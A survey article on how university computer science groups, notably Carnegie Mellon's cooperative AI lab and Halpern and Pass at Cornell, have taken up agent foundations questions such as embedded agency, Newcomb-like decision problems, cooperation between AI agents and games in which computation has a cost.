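# Academic Computer Science Groups Working on Agent Foundations Questions

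## The questions and the university groups that worked on them

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they should reason, with the aim of making advanced AI safe. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a future AI system. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers published a technical agenda in December 2014. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute gave the agenda a new title beginning with "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to help distinguish it from a second agenda. Computer scientists at a handful of universities have worked on the same questions or closely related ones. Some took the questions from safety researchers, while others had reached them years earlier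 through game theory, logic or machine learning.

### Who posed the questions

MIRI argued for doing theory first by analogy with chess. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cited an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle choose a move by searching the tree of possible continuations. The full tree is too large to build, so this was not a practical program, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable theory of general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people, because they did not think testing alone could justify trusting one.

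Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a reasoner facing a box that contains a complicated contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can model a reasoner who does not know which contraption is in the box, but not one who knows the contraption exactly and still cannot work out where the ball will land. This is because the theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein called the second condition logical uncertainty and pointed out that almost all practical reasoning involves it.

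They chose problems by asking whether progress was possible now, whether few others were working on them, whether a solution would help with safety in particular, and whether it would be dangerous to leave the work to AI systems. They left out program verification because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". The agenda was therefore designed to list problems they thought universities were neglecting, but some academic work on these problems already existed. On logical uncertainty, for example, they cited earlier work by Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell.

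A second set of questions came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. It focuses on "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In the preface to its research agenda, the center named threats and conflict involving powerful AI systems as perhaps one of the largest sources of such suffering. This concern leads to questions in game theory, including how an AI system could make a commitment that others believe, what changes when agents can read each other's source code, and whether two parties can bargain in a way that makes a breakdown less damaging. When a reader asked whether the unusual motive led to different technical goals, the agenda's author replied that it changed the priorities, but that the chosen directions should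 also be valuable to people who do not share the focus on suffering, so an academic could work on these questions without sharing the motive.

### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), published five years after MIRI's first agenda, is the fullest informal statement of MIRI's questions. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can act directly on his brain. Emmy acts in real life. She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same material as everything else in it.

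Existing theory mostly describes Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which assigns some probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant asked how theory could describe Emmy, an embedded agent, and divided that problem into four questions.

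*Decision theory* is the first part. Emmy's action is one more fact about the world she is modelling, so it is unclear what she means when she asks what would happen if she acted differently. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and decides by searching for proofs about what each act would yield. If it found a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, it would take the five. The statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" would then be true only because the agent does not take the ten. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, that is enough for a proof to exist. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the five.

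The second part is *embedded world-models*. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis, so her collection never includes the true one. Many guarantees in learning theory assume that the learner's collection does include it.

The third part, *robust delegation*, concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor and wants it to serve the same goals. The builder has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and the successor has to learn the goals of a builder that is confused and easy to manipulate. The last part, *subsystem alignment*, concerns the same problem within a single agent. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may set up a process that only tries to make money, and that process may propose plans that make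 money but wreck the world.

Demski and Garrabrant warned that these are facets of one problem. Most of the university work falls under the first two.

### Utility, equilibrium and two theories of choice

Both communities start from expected utility. An agent gives each outcome *o* a number *U(o)* for how good it is, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and takes the act *a* with the highest total:

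$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \text{ given } a)\, U(o)$$

When there are several agents, the outcome for each depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

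| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Decision theorists disagree about what "given *a*" should mean in the formula. Robert Nozick brought the dispute to philosophers' attention in 1969 with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The clear one holds a thousand dollars. The opaque one holds a million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, counting correlations as well as effects. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take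 only the opaque box average 990,000 dollars and agents who take both average 11,000, so an EDT agent takes one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weighs only what its act would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both adds a thousand dollars either way, so a CDT agent takes both. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's choice.

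The dispute between EDT and CDT also arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent plays against a copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein asked what an agent should do against an opponent that makes the same choice 98% of the time. Under EDT, the expected value of cooperating is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 and that of defecting is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06, so an EDT agent cooperates. A CDT agent still defects, because neither player's move affects the other's. The case is a curiosity for people, but Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that software is copied all the time.

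### FOCAL and its agenda

The largest academic effort on these questions is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, earned a doctorate there in 2006 and later became a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke. Carnegie Mellon announced Conitzer's return and the new lab together in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The lab started with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder in Basel that later became Polaris Ventures, and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a London charity that supports research on cooperation among advanced AI systems. In its *Announcements*, the charity called the $500,000 its first major grant and said the lab aimed to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation.

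Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk from 2016 to 2018, then the lab's assistant director during a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and has since moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student of Conitzer's, appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

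Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper sets out the lab's research programme. Many people in AI safety would ask why games between AI systems matter if designers give every system the right goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld answer with an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, *q*, is the lower of the two choices. Humanity wants *q* to be high, and so does each agent, but an agent also gets a small bonus of 4 if its choice is the lower one, or 2 if they tie. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. The table gives one agent's payoff, with its own choice down the side and the other agent's choice along the top. The game is symmetric, so swapping the two choices gives the other agent's payoff.

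| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

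In the top left corner, both agents choose 7 and get 9. Either can get 10 by dropping to 6 while the other stays at 7. The other then does better at 5, which gives it 9, than at 7 or 6, and this continues down to the bottom right, where both choose 0 and get 2. An agent that raises its quality alone from there gets 0. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst outcome in the table for humanity. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up there if each agent's algorithm is based only on that agent's payoff.

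A bonus of 4 is large on a quality scale of 7, but the result doesn't depend on the size of the scale. If quality runs from 0 to 700 in whole steps and the bonus stays at 4, each agent's payoff stays within 0.6% of the scale from what humanity wants, yet the agents still undercut each other all the way to zero. They do so because a one-step cut loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. With a bonus of 1, the cut would lose more than it gained, and both agents choosing the top quality would be an equilibrium. With no bonus, both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, because neither can raise the minimum alone, but it is one of eight on the original scale. The example shows that almost-aligned agents *can* ruin each other. How often real systems face payoffs like these is an empirical question.

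Conitzer (2023) gave real examples, including one involving pricing software, in a talk also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Two sellers on Amazon listed the same book about the genetics of flies. One seller's program kept setting its price just below its rival's, while the other's kept setting its price at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each full round raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and the book passed 20 million dollars before someone stepped in. This did little harm, but the 2010 "flash crash" was more serious. Trading algorithms played a major part in that crash, and the Dow Jones index briefly lost about 9%.

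The rest of the agenda surveys ways to reach cooperation, roughly in order from familiar ones to those that seem far-fetched for people. The first is repetition. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each round counts γ times as much as the one before, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−γ) and defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1−γ), so cooperation holds whenever γ is at least 1/3. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this is too fragile to rely on. Some games happen only once (their example is nuclear war), and in a model of players on a social network that Conitzer had studied with Catherine Moon, a gradual change in the parameters caused a sudden shift from everyone cooperating to no one cooperating. The next approach is disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up options in verifiable steps,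 so that neither is ever vulnerable for long. Deciding whether a given game allows a successful disarmament is computationally hard in general.

The agenda then covers cases with no human precedent: copies that reason about each other, programs that read each other's code, and agents that cannot tell whether they are the real player or a simulation. Each of these setups creates good equilibria but does not remove the bad ones, and in experiments standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection even where cooperation was also stable.

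### Adopted problems and parallel work

A problem is adopted when an academic paper takes it from the safety community and shows this through its citations, funding or authorship. Academic work on the same problem is parallel when it grew from an older academic tradition without that influence. The 2023 agenda meets all three tests for adoption. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite *Embedded Agency*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, and a 2014 paper by Bárász and colleagues on cooperation between programs, which MIRI's agenda had featured. They thank both of the lab's founding funders, and Oesterheld came from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

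Authorship is probably better evidence than funding or citations, because researchers who change institutions take their questions with them. Funding is weaker evidence because funders look for people who are already interested. Conitzer, for example, published on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about agents that forget, in 2015 and on disarmament games with Yuan Deng in 2017, well before the grants. Citations have to be read alongside the others on the same topic. On programs that read each other's code, the agenda cites Bárász and colleagues, but it also cites economists and computer scientists who had the basic idea between 1984 and 2004, so the safety community's contribution there was a new version of an old problem.

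At Cornell, Halpern and Rafael Pass studied games in which computation counts against a player's payoff, so that a player may rationally decline to work out the best move. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, date their first draft to April 2007, seven years before MIRI's agenda. They trace the idea to Herbert Simon in 1955 and to Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein in the 1980s, and they thank the National Science Foundation, the Air Force and Microsoft, among others. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, studied players who fear that others might detect a change of plan. Science and defence agencies again funded the work, and the paper refers back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. On this evidence, both are parallel work. The separation is less clear later, because the Cooperative AI Foundation lists a grant of $123,682 to Halpern, running from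 2023 to 2025, for a project on how agents form and signal intentions.

Reinforcement learning theorists, who study agents that learn from reward by trial and error, came to Emmy's second problem from engineering. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), from Stanford, notes that a practical agent has limited memory and computation at each step, and analyses one that keeps only a compact summary of its past. At the University of Alberta, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed proposed the "big world hypothesis", that the world is always bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds on that hypothesis and models an agent simulated by its environment, which it calls embedded agency. The shared name is weak evidence that the idea was adopted from agent foundations, since anyone who has to fit a learning algorithm onto a real computer would readily encounter the problem of an agent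 too small for its world.

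## Halpern and Pass on games in which computation has a price

Halpern and Pass built their theory around how a reasoner who knows all the relevant facts decides how much effort to spend working out what follows from them. They introduce it with a one-player game. You receive a random odd number, *n* binary digits long, and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays 2 dollars, a wrong one costs 1,000, and declining pays 1 dollar. Standard game theory treats computation as free, so the only rational choice is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar once the number got long enough, and Halpern and Pass wanted a theory under which that choice is rational.

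Guessing is a bad idea for numbers of moderate length. About 3% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, so a player who always says "composite" loses about 27 dollars on average. Even if computation were free, a player would have to be wrong less than about once in 1,000 times to beat the safe dollar. The example stops working beyond roughly 2,900 binary digits, where primes are so rare that a player does better by always saying "composite" than by playing safe. In their slides for a 2010 talk, *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Pass and Halpern used a penalty that grows with the length of the number, which removes the problem.

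### A price on every run

In an ordinary game with private information, each player *i* learns something about the situation, called the player's type *t*, and a strategy is a rule that turns types into actions. In Halpern and Pass's version the player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine reads the type, along with some random bits *r* if it wants them, and outputs an action *a*. A complexity function *C* then gives that run a cost *c*. The cost can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the trouble of finding the program in the first place. The player's utility depends on everyone's types, actions and costs:

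$$a_j = M_j(t_j, r_j), \qquad c_j = C_j(M_j, t_j, r_j), \qquad U_i = \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(t, a, c)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the types and the random bits. A Nash equilibrium is now a choice of machines, one for each player. Because complexity is measured for each run, the same program can have low complexity on easy inputs and high complexity on hard ones. The formula also covers a player who only wants to finish before a rival.

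In the formal version of the prime game, the number has about 100 binary digits, and any machine that does more than print a fixed answer has 2 subtracted from its payoff. Working out the answer then yields 2 − 2 = 0, so the best machine declines to answer and gets 1.

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that theories of rational choice should allow for people's limited ability to compute. Game theorists later did this in two ways. In a 1985 paper, Abraham Neyman modeled players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and using those states did not lower a player's utility. A year later, Ariel Rubinstein let players choose an automaton of any size, but their utility fell as the number of states grew. Halpern and Pass follow Rubinstein, but use Turing machines instead of automata.

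Some standard theorems, including the revelation principle, fail when computation lowers a player's payoff. According to that principle, any equilibrium reached through a trusted mediator can also be reached through a mediator to whom everyone truthfully reports all their private information. Suppose two players each hold a long string of digits. The strings are either identical or match in at most *k* places, and the players want to know which. They only have to send the mediator their first *k* + 1 digits, since strings that agree on all of those must be identical. If sending a whole string lowers a player's payoff by more than the answer raises it, no mediator can get full reports. Halpern and Pass note that Vincent Conitzer, who now directs FOCAL, made a similar point with Tuomas Sandholm in 2004.

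### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomizes. Before this subtraction, the payoff from randomizing is an average of the payoffs from the single moves, so at least one single move does as well against the opponent. A player who randomizes would therefore gain by always making that move, which means neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could win by changing, so the game has no equilibrium.

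The result holds even without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and further steps lower the player's payoff. A machine that tosses at most *T* coins has 2^*T* equally likely results, which it can't divide into three equal groups. It can come extremely close by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four results to the three moves, and tossing again on the fourth. Halpern and Pass point out that if the machine plays rock when it runs out of free tosses, neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. They regard the missing equilibrium as a strength of the theory, because people are bad at randomizing and champions at the game cannot be choosing uniformly, since then they could not expect to beat anyone.

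Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium does exist when randomizing adds no cost, so that a random mixture of deterministic machines costs only as much as the machine it ends up running. The proof assumes that each player has finitely many possible types, that the players choose among mixtures of a finite set of these machines, and that a computer can calculate all the probabilities and payoffs to any precision. It must handle irrational probabilities, because John Nash found that in some games with rational payoffs every equilibrium uses them. Halpern and Pass used a theorem by Alfred Tarski about polynomial inequalities to show that at least one equilibrium uses only probabilities that a machine can compute. The machine then generates random binary digits until they determine which action to take.

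Limiting computation does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015), Halpern, Pass and Reichman studied a contest to solve puzzles built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Players may use any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Whatever program a player picks, a slower one that also runs in polynomial time can solve more puzzles and win. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, provided that sufficiently strong one-way functions exist.

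A hard cap on the number of steps does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Halpern and colleagues describe a game that rewards players for randomizing and then gives a bonus to whoever has more steps left. Generating random bits uses up steps, so each player wants to generate fewer of them, and the game has no equilibrium.

### Counting to one hundred

In experiments, people often cooperate throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds, and Halpern and Pass also used the model to explain why. Under the standard theory, both players should defect in every round. Nothing comes after the last round, so they should defect there. Cooperation in the round before therefore earns no reward, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

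Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, with the payoffs from the previous section, and each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. Both players use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The most profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 4 instead of 3 in that round. After discounting, this gain of 1 is worth 0.95^100, or about 0.006. To deviate in the last round, a machine has to keep track of the round number, which takes memory. Tit for tat needs no memory because the game shows each player the opponent's last move. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by slightly more than 0.006, the deviation leaves that player worse off.

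A machine without memory can't do better either. It could sometimes defect at random, but because it can't distinguish round 100 from round 50, its first defection is at least as likely to come in any given round from the second to the 99th as in the last. An early defection gains 1 and then loses at least 2 in the next round, when the opponent retaliates. Tit for tat against tit for tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Each player earns about 57 over the whole game, so a memory cost of about one ten-thousandth of that total is enough. A 10-round game would need a cost of about 0.6. Halpern and Pass's own payoffs make the last-round gain 2, which doubles these thresholds.

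Neyman had already shown that players limited to small automata can cooperate in such games, but the strategies were complicated. Players had to keep track of a short sequence of random moves, which used up memory they might otherwise use to count rounds. Tit for tat is a far more plausible account of what people do. It is less convincing for software, because the threshold is about half a cent if the payoffs are in dollars, and a program can count to 100 with seven bits of memory.

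A more general worry, which Halpern and Pass acknowledge, is that the right cost function can justify almost any behaviour. Any strategies that a machine can carry out become an equilibrium if every alternative has a high enough cost. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a bother. That's true, but each explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the cost. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they suggest testing for one by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left, like the lap counters used in long swimming races. If players cooperated less with the counter in view, keeping count probably had a cost.

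### Decisions by a single agent

Halpern and Pass (2010), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, applied the same idea to one agent facing an uncertain world. Several well-known biases then look like sensible ways to save computation. Suppose you have to guess whether a value is 0 or 1, with each equally likely. A correct guess is worth 1, each signal you read points to the right answer 70% of the time, and reading a signal reduces your payoff by 0.02. If you go with the majority of five signals, you are right 83.7% of the time. Reading two more would raise that to 87.4%, but the gain of 0.037 is less than the 0.04 deducted for reading them. If you have to fix the number in advance, the best choice is to read five signals and ignore any that follow, even if the later ones would all have pointed the other way. Psychologists call this a first-impression bias.

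Two people who use the same stopping rule can disagree after being presented with the same evidence. Suppose two jurors each stop listening once they lean three signals towards either verdict. One starts out leaning one signal towards innocence and the other starts neutral. Two signals for innocence arrive, followed by a long run for guilt. The first juror stops after the second signal, convinced of innocence, while the other keeps listening and ends up convinced of guilt.

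Status quo bias works similarly. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones less often than newcomers did. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the time.

Taking computation into account also changes what information is worth. In one example, a safe contains a secret number worth a million dollars to you. The combination has 40 binary digits, and you have time to try 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Someone offers to sell you the first 20 digits. In standard decision theory, information is valuable if it changes your beliefs about what matters to you, and these digits don't change your beliefs about the secret number. But they raise your chance of opening the safe from about one in a million, worth about 95 cents, to certainty. Halpern and Pass call this gain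 in expected value the value of computational information.

Halpern and Pass's formal model lets an agent give positive probability to states in which a prime number is composite, or in which a program halts sooner than it really does. Philosophers call these "impossible" possible worlds. The model allows them because an agent that can't check whether a number is prime has to be able to doubt it. Halpern and Pass credit the basic idea of counting the costs of thinking to I. J. Good, who included them in a theory of rationality in 1952, and Eric Horvitz, who from 1987 studied when a system should stop deliberating and act.

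### Agents with a handful of states

Halpern and Pass also tried Neyman's approach of limiting computation, with their Cornell colleague Lior Seeman. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman 2014) reviews the results. An earlier paper by Andrea Wilson had found the best automaton for judging a fact that never changes. This automaton ignores all but the two most informative signals, and it rarely leaves either end of its row of states once it gets there, so the order of the evidence matters. Two such automata that start one state apart can reach opposite conclusions.

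In one test by Halpern and colleagues, conditions switch between good and bad with probability 0.001 each round. A risky action yields 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, while a safe action yields 0. The agent never sees its payoff, and it receives one of four signals only when it takes the risky action. The strongest good signal appears 40% of the time in good conditions and 10% of the time in bad ones. The strongest bad signal appears 10% of the time in good conditions and 40% of the time in bad ones.

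Their automaton plays safe in state 0 and occasionally moves to state 1 to check the conditions. In state 1 and above, it takes the risk, moves up a state on the strongest good sign, moves down a state on the strongest bad one, and ignores the rest. An agent that always knew the conditions would average 0.5, and one that acted at random would average 0. The automaton averages more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two. Halpern, Pass and Seeman proved that as the number of states grows, its average approaches that of an agent that always knows the conditions, provided that conditions change rarely enough and the automaton explores often enough relative to how often they change. The automaton also resembles the model that best predicted people's choices in a forecasting contest on similar tasks.

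### The cost of choosing a machine

Suppose that in the prime game you choose your machine after seeing the number. If the number is prime, the best machine just prints "prime" and stops, which is correct and takes almost no computation. But you can't know that this machine is best without working out whether the number is prime. The model counts the computation a machine does against the player, but not the computation needed to choose the machine. It also assumes that players know, or have beliefs about, how much computation every machine would use, and forming those beliefs takes computation too. The theory is meant to describe limited reasoners, but it seems to assume that they have unlimited computation when they choose a machine.

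In a 2011 summary of their work, Halpern and Pass called this perhaps the key issue. They answered in part that the model suits players who know the game well from experience and choose a machine before they see the particular input. It also allows for players who are uncertain about running times. They considered having the machines compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions, and counting that computation against the player, but then it becomes unclear what the best choice is for a player who has no probabilities yet. An abstract of their National Science Foundation grant, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, also raises the question of where beliefs about running times come from, and states, "Clearly they, too, must be computed."

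The more promising idea was to start each player with a few machines that it understands. The player can then act or think, and thinking may produce more machines or better estimates of the ones it has. After each bout of thinking, it can act or think again. This is closer to how a chess player works. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the player still needs an estimate of what more thinking would bring, and the model doesn't count the computation needed to form that estimate.

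Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They defined the best agent as the one whose program does best in a given set of environments, out of all the programs its hardware can run. The agent just runs this program, so it doesn't have to reason about how to reason. Its designer has to find the program instead. That is acceptable for an engineer with time to spare, but it doesn't help an agent that has to improve its own reasoning.

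### Beliefs about unproved facts

MIRI's question about logical uncertainty concerns the beliefs that Halpern and Pass take as given. Suppose you can have either $0.60 or a number of dollars equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. In their model, you might assign probability one half to each value, find that computing the digit costs too much, and take the $0.60. The one half is an input, and the model doesn't explain why it should be one half or how it should change after an hour of partial work.

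*Logical Induction* (2016), by MIRI researchers, describes one way such numbers could be produced. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them at limited risk. One of the paper's listed goals is that an agent should put only enough effort into a mathematical question to make the right decision clear. This goal is close to Halpern and Pass's subject, and the paper cites Simon and Russell for related ideas.

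Andrew Critch and David Krueger point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. They also argue that Halpern and Pass's approach is unrealistic in using a probability to describe a limited agent's view of an unfinished computation. An agent that follows the laws of probability has to give equal probability to logically equivalent statements, and finding out which statements are equivalent takes computation. The impossible worlds answer part of this objection, because they allow an agent to be wrong about mathematics. But unlike logical induction, they place no limits on which errors are reasonable.

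*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), a joint paper from Carnegie Mellon and MIRI, replaces the price on computation with learning. Its authors think no theory can tell an agent how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours, on any given problem. They instead require an agent facing a long series of choices to keep testing every efficiently computable rule that promises more than the agent expects to get, and to reject a rule only if it fails to deliver. Such an agent eventually treats remote digits of π as random. This is an adopted problem, since one of the paper's authors worked at MIRI.

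Halpern and Pass's work is parallel to MIRI's agenda but began years earlier, and much of its motivation came from cryptography. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) cites many papers on secret sharing, zero-knowledge proofs and repeated games between automata. Halpern and Pass wanted to know when people would choose to run a security protocol as designed, even if they could save effort or gain by cheating. Besides the funders named in the previous section, they thanked the US Army Research Office and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, and Pass later had support from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The grant abstract lists social science, security and networks as applications and doesn't mention AI safety.

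Money from safety funders came after the main theory, which was more than ten years old by 2020. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and listed Halpern among the center's co-investigators and collaborators. One suggested topic was what people's computational limits imply about the structure of human values. *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020), a Cornell paper that extends the automata work to slot machines with unknown odds, acknowledges the Army, the National Science Foundation and an "Open Philosophy Foundation", presumably a slip for Open Philanthropy. Some of the later theory concerns players with imperfect recall, a subject that *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) draws on.

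### Paying for reasoning steps

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users pay for all the text a model generates, including reasoning they never see. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws on Simon to describe AI agents as constantly having to decide how much computation, money and human attention to devote to a decision. It offers this as a way of thinking about software and does not provide a theory of equilibrium.

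Other recent work limits computation, as Neyman did. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models traders as programs with finite memory. Such a program has finitely many internal states, so when it generates actions on its own, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), which applies game theory to cryptography, players choose randomized polynomial-time programs, much as in the contest with one-way functions.

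*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on paying for computation, though in it one party chooses the amount and another pays. It studies companies that sell answers from language models and decide how much reasoning each answer gets. In one example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or with 90% accuracy at a cost of 1 dollar, and it adds a 25% margin either way. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user. After paying, the user is 1.09 dollars better off with the cheaper answer but only 55 cents better off with the expensive one. The provider earns 6 cents on the cheaper answer and 25 cents on the expensive one. Its only rival offers the user worse value than either, so the provider sells the expensive answer and keeps the customer. Together, the user and provider end up 35 cents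 worse off than they would with the cheaper answer.

Unlike rock-paper-scissors when randomizing lowers a player's payoff, this market always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved this by finding a quantity that rises whenever a provider gains by changing its reasoning level. There are finitely many combinations of levels, so these changes must eventually stop. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found that the market's inefficiency reached 19%. They propose an auction in which providers bid on both price and quality, and prove that it leads to the efficient amount of reasoning. Their work builds on research into auctions and markets for AI services, a separate academic tradition that also came to study the price of computation.

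## Halpern and coauthors on players whose intentions may leak

Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player changes strategy, the others keep theirs. Halpern and Pass kept that assumption in their work on costly computation but dropped it in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, where "translucent" means that a player's intentions may leak. Their example is two large firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a much larger penalty *p*, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board first, and the discussion may leak. Suppose each firm thinks that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Switching to suing gains *r* but costs *p*ε on average. If the reward is 1 million dollars and the penalty is 50 million, a chance of a leak above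 2% is enough to deter both firms. Halpern and Pass also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

The same reasoning works with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section. Suppose you intend to cooperate and are sure the other player will too, which gives you 3. If you switched to defection, the other player would notice with probability *a* and defect as well, leaving you with 1. Otherwise you would get 4. Cooperating is rational if

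$$3 \ge 4(1-a) + 1 \cdot a = 4 - 3a,$$

which means that *a* must be at least 1/3. The weight on the next round had the same threshold in the repeated game.

If you think the other player will cooperate only with probability β, the condition becomes *a*β ≥ 1/3, because being noticed only hurts you if the other player would otherwise have cooperated. If β is 1/2, the detection probability must be at least 2/3 for you to cooperate. If β is below 1/3, defecting is better even if the other player is certain to notice.

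### What would happen if a player switched

Halpern and Pass describe a game using a set of possible states, each specifying what every player does and believes. They add a function based on the work of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis on counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened. Given a state, a player and a strategy, the function picks the closest state in which the player uses that strategy, which is the original state if the player already uses it. Otherwise, the other players may act differently in the new state. If the switch would set off a chain of reactions, the closest state is the one reached after the reactions have ended.

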